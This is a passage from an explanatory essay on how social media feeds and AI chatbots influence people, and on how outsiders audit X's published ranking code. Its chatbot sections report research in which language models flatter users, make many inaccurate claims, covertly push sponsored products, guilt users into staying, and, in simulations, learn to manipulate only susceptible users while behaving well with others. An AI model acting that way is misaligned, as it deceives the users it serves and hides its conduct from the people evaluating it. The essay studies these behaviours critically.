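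The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so the same rankings might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. Even so, the result is modest for a deliberate attempt to change attitudes over six months. Gauthier and colleagues tested a feed that X was using, whereas these researchers designed their own. They showed that a ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's ordinary ranking makes those feelings worse than a chronological feed would.

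### Slanted video recommendations

Some critics make the stronger claim that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to more extreme views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on a copy of YouTube that they built. In four experiments, they showed 8,883 Americans real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

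In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while the other group got two from each side. Sessions averaged 23 minutes. That is short compared with long-term use of YouTube, but the typical persuasion experiment that Liu and colleagues reviewed lasted less than two minutes.

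Slanted recommendations reduced the share of liberal videos in conservatives' choices by 12 percentage points, about as much as if conservatives had picked at random from the videos offered. Among liberals, they increased that share by 6 points. Slanted recommendations also sometimes changed how long people watched. In one experiment, they led moderates who started with a liberal video to watch for 7.3 minutes longer. In another, they led moderates who started with a conservative video to stop 4.9 minutes sooner.

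Opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the researchers could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. They found only two shifts, both in one of the minimum wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

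The fourth experiment tested the step-by-step version of the claim. Participants watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and which series they watched made no difference to their opinions. The recommendations the researchers had collected from YouTube didn't become more extreme, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

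These results count against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalises most of its viewers. They are much weaker evidence about the effect on someone who watches for an hour every night for three years, or on a small group who are unusually easy to influence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The experiment's recommendations also ignored viewers' personal histories, and YouTube may have fixed an earlier problem before the researchers collected the videos. But critics who accept these points still need evidence for the slower or rarer effect, because a short experiment's failure to rule it out is no reason to believe it exists.

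### Advertisements matched to personality

The most famous claim about online political influence concerns advertisements, which platforms select with a different system from the one that runs the feed. Cambridge Analytica was a British consultancy that worked for Trump's 2016 campaign. In 2018 newspapers reported that it had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality quiz that also collected information about quiz-takers' friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. Cambridge Analytica's chief executive had boasted that the company could predict the personality of every adult in the United States, and many people concluded that advertisements tailored to those personalities had helped Trump win.

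There is little evidence for that conclusion. Brad Parscale, who ran the campaign's digital operation, said that it hadn't used the personality profiles and that he doubted they worked. He had an obvious reason to credit his own team, but the British data protection regulator examined Cambridge Analytica's records and reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods, and that some of its own staff had doubted the accuracy of its predictions.

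Matching advertisements to personality may still work when others do it. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that it produced up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases. In their best-known test, Facebook users saw beauty advertisements written for extraverts or for introverts. The campaign reached more than three million people, who made about 390 purchases. At that level, a 50% increase raises purchases from about one per ten thousand people to one and a half.

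Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that even this increase might not have come from the matching. Facebook's software chose which people within each target group saw an advertisement, favoring those most likely to respond. The people who saw the matching advertisement could therefore have differed from those who saw the other one. Without random assignment, nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to the wording.

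Later studies suggest that tailoring political messages to their audience gives a modest advantage at most. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2024) found that people rated political advertisements as somewhat more persuasive when the advertisements matched their personality, but people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) measured attitudes directly, using several personal characteristics to pick the message most likely to persuade each person. In one study, targeting was on average at least 70% more effective than the alternatives, but mainly on one of the two issues tested. Using more than one characteristic added nothing, which casts doubt on the value of profiles with thousands of data points.

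Removing political advertisements also seems to change little. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, part of the Meta election project, found that removing them for randomly chosen users before the 2020 election had no detectable effects on those users' political attitudes. Many of the advertisements were aimed at people who already supported the candidate, so they may have reached few people who could still be persuaded.

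Ranked feeds may still be able to persuade people. A personality profile is a rough guess about someone, while a feed can adjust to that person's reactions to hundreds of items a day. However, it adjusts to keep them engaged, and a post can do that without changing their opinions. Cambridge Analytica, by contrast, wanted to change votes but had no good way to tell whether it had.

### What attitude surveys leave out

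All these experiments compare people living in the same society at the same time. If ranked feeds reward angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and people on chronological feeds will read those too. An experiment that changes only some people's feeds can't detect this, because the effect reaches both groups. Milli and colleagues raise this point about the Facebook and Instagram results. Feeds could therefore do more harm than the experiments show, but finding out would require a different method, such as comparing whole countries or periods.

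The participants were also all American adults, most of the experiments took place around an election, and none of them tested TikTok's feed. Opinions about political parties may be among the hardest to change. A feed might have much more influence on what someone thinks about a new diet, a distant war or their own appearance.

Even a perfect measurement of attitudes would not show whether a feed had undermined users' rational autonomy, because people can change their minds for good or bad reasons. Suppose two people switch on X's ranked feed and both come to see inflation as a priority. One has read posts with accurate figures on food prices, checked them against her shopping bills and concluded that she had underestimated the problem. The other has seen so many angry posts about inflation that it now comes to mind first. A survey would record the same change for both, but only the second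 person's reasoning has plausibly been impaired.

Researchers could try to tell such cases apart. They could test whether people respond to reasons by showing participants good evidence against their new opinion and seeing whether those from the ranked feed were less willing to reconsider than those from the chronological one. They could test whether people endorse the change by explaining what the feed had done and asking participants whether they still stood by the opinion. Gauthier and colleagues measured people's opinions, party loyalties, engagement and life satisfaction, none of which shows either.

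A null result is equally hard to interpret. The woman who lost forty minutes to videos would probably have given the same answers about Trump, Ukraine and the opposing party before and after. Even if she spent every evening that way against her own wishes, an experiment on political attitudes would find no effect on her. She has lost control over her time, and the best evidence on that comes from how people use time limits and what they say about their own viewing habits.

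A few studies ask people what they regret. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) combined 34,000 smartphone screenshots with participants' own accounts and found that people were more likely to regret using social media than any other kind of app. Their regret depended on what they did in those apps. One participant almost never regretted messages or calls with people she knew, but often regretted reading the comments under political news. The study compared activities rather than feeds, so it can't show how much of the regret a chronological feed would prevent.

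Experiments that try to encourage reflection are rarer still. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that prompts people to think about what they want from a feed while they are scrolling. Content that the tool's users had asked for made up 49% of their feeds, compared with 20% for people who had to leave the feed to change their preferences. The tool's users consistently described themselves as more reflective. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but neither of these two differences was statistically significant. The tool did not significantly change how much people saw of the content they had asked to avoid.

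## Do chatbots persuade in ways that feeds cannot?

A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a chatbot writes its message for one person and can change its approach after every reply. Suppose a man opposes subsidies for heat pumps because his own house is old and draughty. A feed might show him a video in favour of them, but the video can't respond to his point about the house. A chatbot can, and if he then says he couldn't afford a heat pump anyway, it can respond to that too. If its memory is switched on, it may still have a record of his draughty house next month.

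The experiments on chatbots also differ from the evidence on feeds because they tested deliberate persuasion. Researchers told the chatbots to change people's minds, whereas X's ranking shifted some opinions even though, as far as anyone knows, it was designed to increase engagement. The results show what a chatbot can do when somebody wants it to persuade, but they provide much less evidence about its effect on users who make ordinary requests, such as asking for a recipe.

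### What made chatbots more persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with the model, and rated the statement again. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

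GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than when it showed people a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Some of that advantage may come from length, since a conversation of seven exchanges can include far more material than 200 words.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
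| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | +3.50 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.32 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to how OpenAI trained the later one after its basic training. Choosing among candidate replies also made a small open model, which can run on a laptop, as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o, so persuasive software is not limited to the largest companies.

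The small effect of personal information is evidence against the fear that Cambridge Analytica made famous. But even a model given no personal information in advance could adapt to what people told it during the conversation, so the last row doesn't measure everything a chatbot gains from addressing one person.

An earlier experiment seemed to find a larger role for personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, had people debate online against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about them, such as age, education and political affiliation. The final version, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2025, had 900 participants. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time. Without the facts, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.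 This suggests the facts helped, but a clear lead with them and an unclear one without them don't prove it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, found mixed results and recommends asking which kinds of tailoring work, and by how much.

### The debaters and the fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points, and no debater did better than the AI's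 average.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Typed text therefore suited the AI unusually well, and its advantage may not carry over to a conversation on a doorstep.

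The advantage did extend to donations. In another experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser whose firm had raised funds for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, talking with a canvasser increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking with the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

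Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. An effect of about two points is still notable for a single conversation of about 15 minutes, but the researchers paid people to take part. Few people choose to spend their free time arguing about public policy, whereas using a feed takes no such effort.

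### Many claims, some of them false

Offering people evidence looks like rational persuasion, so in this respect a chatbot looks better than an angry post. It is odd to object to someone changing their mind because they heard many relevant facts.

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in six or seven replies is making more than five per reply, and people are unlikely to check them all at that rate. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, people are responding to reasons. In the third, they are responding to the number of claims, and would be nearly as impressed by as many bad arguments. The data don't show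 which explanation is right.

In the 2025 study, most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, according to a language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the later GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, conversations contained 22.1 claims on average, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

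The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, since a model was no more persuasive after researchers told it to make things up. It seems more likely that a model runs out of true claims when it produces a large number of them.

But in the 2026 experiments, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. The man with the draughty house could weigh everything he heard carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because the claims were false. His ability to reason would be intact, but he would be basing his decisions on considerations that aren't really reasons. Researchers could test whether people remain responsive to evidence by correcting the false claims a week later and seeing whether their opinions move back. If they did, the conversation would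 have misinformed people without making them less responsive to evidence.

Chatbots also compete with sources that are far from truthful. Some models in the 2026 study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and someone who gets an argument about immigration from one of those models might otherwise have got it from a campaign leaflet.

### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more common. Companies don't usually train chatbots to win political arguments, but if people prefer hearing that they are right, this process rewards flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. These judgements have the same weakness as clicks, since they record how someone reacted at the time.

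Training a chatbot to win users' approval can also reward it for manipulating only a few of them. Suppose 98 of every 100 users approve of an honest answer with probability 0.8 and a manipulative one with probability 0.3. The other two, who are lonely or easily led, approve of the honest answer with probability 0.4 and the manipulative one with probability 0.9. A chatbot that is honest with everyone wins approval 79.2% of the time, and one that manipulates everyone wins it 31.2% of the time. A chatbot that can recognise the two susceptible users and manipulates only them reaches 80.2%, one percentage point more than the honest one. A company that tested this chatbot on ordinary users would not see the manipulation.

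Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in simulations in 2024. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. Extra safety training and using a second model to screen the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. As with the simulated feeds, the researchers had deliberately included susceptible users in the simulation.

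In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users too readily. The company explained that it had begun to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would produce more flattery.

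This is good evidence that approval can reward flattery, but it does not show that any company's chatbot has learned to seek out its most susceptible users. That result has so far come only from simulations.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Like feeds, many of these apps earn more when people stay longer, but their users sometimes say goodbye before leaving, and the chatbot can reply. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user in short chats on six popular apps, say goodbye after four exchanges, and record the reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others described the character grabbing the user's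 arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, used no such tactics. This shows that companion chatbots can work without them, but we can't tell from the audit whether the other companies intended the behavior or just didn't train their chatbots to avoid it.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a plain goodbye, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Curiosity explained much of this effect. Under the more aggressive tactics, some people wrote back out of annoyance and many out of politeness. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time under any of the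 tactics.

About three-quarters of the people who kept writing after one of these replies repeated that they wanted to leave. The chatbots argue with users who have said they want to stop, whereas an infinite feed only leaves out the stopping point, so its designers can say they never knew a user wanted to stop.

However, the delays were short, and the participants were saying goodbye because the researchers had told them to. The tactic also depends on people saying goodbye, which they did in only 12% to 23% of conversations in three other datasets. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app. A company that looked only at minutes per session would miss this risk of losing users, much as a platform does when it makes its feed too tempting.

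### A shop assistant with a sponsor

A chatbot that recommends products can serve the buyer or the seller. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people who regularly read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue, a random fifth of which had secretly been designated "sponsored". If sponsorship had no effect on their choices, they would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

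| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Replacing the search box with a chatbot made little difference to sales of sponsored books, but telling the chatbot to sell them increased sales greatly. Sales dropped when the researchers added warnings and labels, though the drop could be due to chance. Only 22% of the people the chatbot openly tried to persuade, and 15% of those it tried to persuade covertly, noticed any bias. The chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but sales were most closely linked to raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. Labelling a book as sponsored doesn't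 reveal that the chatbot is underselling the others.

People could later swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction. It may also show that participants cared little about their books, since about two-thirds gave up a book worth several dollars for one dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups facing a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who would otherwise have kept their book.

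### Advertisements in ChatGPT

The advertisements in ChatGPT work differently from the chatbot in that experiment. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. Labelled ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the low-cost "Go" plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and never influence its answers.

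ChatGPT chooses advertisements much as a feed ranks content. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, uses them to find possible matches, and uses a language model to nominate candidates. Relevance and advertisers' bids help determine which one appears. If personalisation is on, the system can also draw on past chats, saved memories and the advertisements someone has clicked or hidden. Users can turn personalisation off, and those on the free plan can remove advertisements in return for fewer messages and features.

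OpenAI says that advertisers never see these conversations, only totals such as views and clicks. But *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes tools that make it easier for advertisers to send OpenAI their "conversion data", meaning records of purchases and other results.

OpenAI's *Ad policies*, as updated in November 2026, also rules out advertisements in conversations where a user shows grief, loneliness, serious money trouble or an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. To apply this rule, software has to recognise such users, and a seller who wanted to exploit them would need the same ability. These users' protection depends on a policy that OpenAI can change.

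If OpenAI's description is right, we can learn little about these advertisements from the 61% figure, because the model giving the advice isn't the one selling. The figure is more relevant to a newer format. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that a business sponsors and that people can talk to after clicking its advertisement. 최 (2026), in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, reported that they carry an advertising label and stay separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Someone who clicks on a shoe company's advertisement presumably expects its agent to recommend that company's shoes. But labels had little effect in the book experiment, so it would be worth testing whether people remember whose agent it is ten minutes into a friendly conversation.

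In October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in most countries. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to target advertisements. In conversation, people may state interests that Meta would otherwise have to guess from behaviour, such as how long they pause on a post.

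An assistant could also work against the seller, by skipping sponsored results or reordering a feed to its user's instructions, if platforms allow it. Gamba and colleagues compare this situation to that of ad blockers after Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions in 2019. The rules limited the filtering that extensions could perform, though they didn't ban ad blockers, and Firefox kept the older, more flexible system. Many AI agents now connect to other services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to an industry foundation. Platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, but organisations representing users have no formal place there.

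## What can users and outsiders find out about these systems?

A user who loses forty minutes to videos may want to know why the app showed her the first one. The company keeps much of its ranking system secret, partly to stop rivals copying it and partly to stop spammers getting round it. Even if it told her everything, its engineers couldn't readily say why the neural network that made the crucial prediction rated that video so highly. She also has nothing to compare her feed with. Newspaper readers all get the same edition, but each user's feed is different, so if the app shows her more gambling videos than it shows her neighbour, neither of them will notice.

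Trade secrecy, uninterpretable models and personalisation need different remedies. A company can end the secrecy by publishing its code, but the code won't explain the neural network's decisions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such networks are making more and more of the decisions, in ways even the company's own engineers can't follow (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Because feeds are personalised, someone has to collect a great many of them to find out whether teenagers see more diet videos than adults, however much code the company has published.

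### What X has published

X has disclosed more than any other large social network, so its releases are the best test of what disclosure can achieve. When the company, then called Twitter, first published its code in March 2023, Elon Musk said anyone would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users".

| Release | Code | Score weights | Trained ranking model | Training data |
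|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Large parts, with much of the safety code missing | In an accompanying file | Withheld | Withheld |
| September 2025 | An update of the same code | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| January 2026 | A new, rewritten system | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| May 2026 | Adds content classifiers and the placing of advertisements | Withheld | Small demonstration version | Withheld |
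| August 2026 | Adds training code and most filters | Published | Live version withheld | Invented data only |

When Twitter published its recommendation code in 2023, it said it had left out code that would endanger users' safety and privacy or help bad actors (Social Media Today, 2023). Outsiders still learned some things the company probably hadn't meant to reveal. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) describes code that recorded whether a tweet's author was Elon Musk and kept similar statistics on prominent Democrats and Republicans. These statistics went into the system Twitter used to evaluate experiments. Twitter soon deleted this code from the public version, but it may have kept collecting the statistics.

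The release also produced false alarms. Some readers claimed that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, but Messing found that the code belonged to Spaces, the company's live audio product. Readers also disagreed about whether a reply counted as much as 27 likes or 27 retweets, a twofold difference in the reply's weight.

The 2025 version had about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back to either its source or something X had not released. They found 13 of these gaps. All 30 score weights, for example, had a placeholder value of zero. The trained ranking model was also missing, so nobody could tell from the code how much a paid checkmark, one of the model's inputs, affected a post's score. Another 36 references to missing settings looked like gaps but belonged to old code that no longer ran.

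The 2025 code could also use X's language model, Grok, to attach labels such as "spam", "low quality" and "slop" to posts. The release did not define these words, and a label's name is weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer give an example from Meta, whose AI agent Muse received a list of blocked sites called "safety blocklist" that included the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

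The January 2026 release drew much the same complaints. X withheld the score weights "for security reasons", and Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. The August release partly addressed these complaints. X published the weights and, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, the code it uses to train and run its ranking model, Phoenix, along with invented data for experiments.

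Readers of the August code have found rules that outsiders could not have established without it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a predicted reply counts for 20 points instead of the usual 5 when the viewer and the author of an original post follow each other. A filter written for Brazil's 2026 elections removes certain posts from recommendations. X also applies 26 more checks to a stranger's post than to one from an account the viewer follows, which would explain why some authors keep their regular readers but suddenly stop reaching new ones.

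*What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the same code, lists what X left out, including the live model's learned numbers, the instructions given to Grok, the ad auction and the code that assembles each user's history. X also replaced several thresholds for harmful content with the dummy value 9.99.

### What an outsider can reproduce

With the August release, an outsider can reproduce X's scoring arithmetic but not anyone's feed. If Phoenix predicts a 2% chance that the woman will reply to a post, that adds 0.1 to the post's score, while a 0.2% chance adds 0.01. Only X knows which prediction applies to her, because only X has the live model and her history. An outsider could train a copy of Phoenix on the invented data, but its predictions would be based on the behavior of invented people.

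The question people ask most often is whether X favours one side in politics. The published formula has no term for politics, but that doesn't rule out a bias. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) presents the argument that Musk no longer needs to have his views written into the code, because a model trained on engagement can learn on its own that anger keeps people on the platform. If conservative posts draw more replies, the model will predict more replies to conservative posts. Nobody can confirm or refute this from the code. The best evidence that the ranked feed tilted to the right in 2023 came from Gauthier and colleagues, who examined the posts it showed people.

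X's 2025 code contained a label for each post's political leaning. A comment beside it read "Used only for metrics tracking", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this. The code could also record how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each identified viewer had received. That logging was off by default, and the release doesn't show whether X had turned it on.

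Outsiders also can't confirm that the code X publishes is the code it runs. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the first public repository had only two substantial updates in the next two and a half years. X has updated its newer repository more often. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July 2026 to publish the company's entire code after a security review and to invite third parties to check it against the live system. Such a check would remove one major doubt about the releases, but reviewers would still have to interpret a neural network.

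### What the apps tell their users

Many apps offer users short explanations of what they are shown. On Facebook and Instagram, people can choose "Why am I seeing this ad?" from a menu on an advertisement. Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested Facebook's version in 2018 by buying advertisements and comparing the targeting they had chosen with the explanations recipients saw. Apart from basics such as age and location, each explanation included at most one characteristic, usually the most common of those the advertiser had used. If an advertiser targeted people interested in both football and payday loans, the explanation might mention only football.

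Meta has since added more detail to its explanations. In 2023, for example, it added summaries of how people's activity on and off its apps informs the models that choose advertisements. But the explanations still concern why someone belongs to the audience, with little about why the advertisement appeared when it did. Suppose a man sees a betting company's advertisement at half past midnight, just after his team has lost. The explanation "You are over 25 and interested in football" is true, but it was equally true that morning. Meta lets advertisers choose the hours when an advertisement runs, and its own software also picks the moment. If the offer works because he is tired and annoyed, the explanation leaves out what he would most need to know.

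According to Social Media Today, X wants its new tool, Under the Hood, to let users check whether X is restricting their posts, judge X's fairness and understand their own feeds. So far the tool helps mainly with restrictions. It gives users a file listing any labels X has applied to their account or posts over the past month, and since September it has also told them when local laws reduced a post's visibility (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). Only users who have posted at least ten times in the past month qualify, so the woman in the example, who only watches, would get nothing.

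Even users who qualify may struggle with the tool. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticizes it for providing aggregate statistics in a raw data file. Social Media Today reported that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, has suggested that users give the source code and their account data to a chatbot and ask what affects their posts. This could work quite well for a rule written in the code, such as the limit on posts by the same author. But the chatbot would have to guess the reasons for a prediction by Phoenix, and a user could easily mistake the guess for an explanation.

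### How outsiders investigate

When a company can't or won't explain its system, researchers can study what the system does. One way is to create test accounts, have software operate them in a fixed way and record what they receive. One such audit found that X's default feed leaned to the right for new accounts during the 2024 American presidential election. Because researchers control what each account does, they can change one thing at a time. But a new account run by software poorly represents someone with ten years of history on a platform, and software doesn't linger over a video for personal reasons as a person might.

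Users can also donate their data to researchers, since European law entitles them to a copy of what a company holds about them. Karan Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used the viewing histories of 347 TikTok users to estimate that between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos drew on interests the system had already inferred. The system may have shown the rest to explore people's tastes, or for reasons the data don't reveal. Donors are volunteers, so they may differ from other users. Their files record what they watched, but not what the system predicted or which videos it passed over.

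Researchers can use browser extensions to run experiments on real people's feeds. Piccardi and colleagues used one to show that moving hostile political posts up or down X's feed changes how people feel about the other party. But an extension can rearrange only what the platform has already sent, and it depends on companies that may not welcome it. The Chrome rules that Gamba and colleagues discuss are one example of this dependence. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. Facebook said the project broke its data collection rules and put people's privacy at risk.

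Leaked documents can reveal what a company knew and decided. The papers that Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021 showed that it had once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. Its data scientists found that posts that attracted these reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material, and in 2020 the company cut the weight to zero. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from test accounts. But the leaker chooses which documents to release, and outsiders can't request others, such as a memo that would show whether managers took a proposal seriously.

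Lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents, though the public may never see them. In 2024 Kentucky sued TikTok and failed to black out parts of its complaint properly, so journalists could read them. According to the complaint, TikTok had tested a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after an hour, and found that it reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok replied that the state had picked misleading quotations and taken old documents out of context. This is a fair worry about court documents in general, because lawyers quote what helps their case, but it seems less serious for a measured reduction this small.

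An experiment can show that a feed is skewed without showing why, whereas the code can help researchers trace the cause to the search for candidate posts, the score weights or a boost for paying users. Researchers have seldom been able to use both. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, had inspected source code.

### What European law requires

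Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must explain which criteria matter most and why, and describe any options users have to change them. Platforms don't have to give numerical weights. A platform could presumably write that it considers how likely people are to like or reply to a post, without adding that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

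It can also be unclear what counts as a main parameter. The 2025 version of X's code had channels, off by default, for finding "evergreen" posts, which X selects by criteria it hasn't published. Bekavac and Mayer think these channels would plausibly belong in the Article 27 description if X uses them.

Under Article 40 of the DSA, regulators can require a very large platform, meaning one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to explain how its recommender system works. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to public data, such as posts and their view counts, without undue delay. Getting internal data under Article 40(4) takes longer. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, study risks that the DSA recognises, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply to a national regulator,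 which vets them and sends the platform a request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets.

The detailed rules for access to internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. A year later, Bekavac and Mayer still described code audits under Article 40 as something for the future, though they expected requests to become more common. Their own audit relied on what X had chosen to publish, and they offer its 13 dead ends as a list of things to request. Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes source code. Article 40 will be most useful to researchers if they can use it to get records of which settings were active and what real users saw, which voluntary releases lack.

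The main enforcement over data access has concerned public data. In October 2025 the European Commission issued preliminary findings, which the companies can contest, that Meta's and TikTok's data-access procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches, one of which was failing to give researchers proper access to public data. The other two concerned the design of the paid checkmark and X's public archive of advertisements, and none of the three concerned how X ranks posts.

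These cases show that a legal right to data may be of little use if the company controls the application form. X's openness was also limited. When it first released its code in 2023, it had just raised the price of bulk data to about $500,000 a year, according to Messing, so few researchers could afford to check what the code did in practice.

### Does transparency protect autonomy?

One argument for disclosure is that people can't judge an influence they don't know about. Disclosure also sometimes gives users information they can act on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the 2023 formula gave a high weight to negative feedback, so users could improve their feeds by spending some time telling the system what they didn't want. Someone who assumed the "not interested" button did nothing would then have a reason to use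 it.

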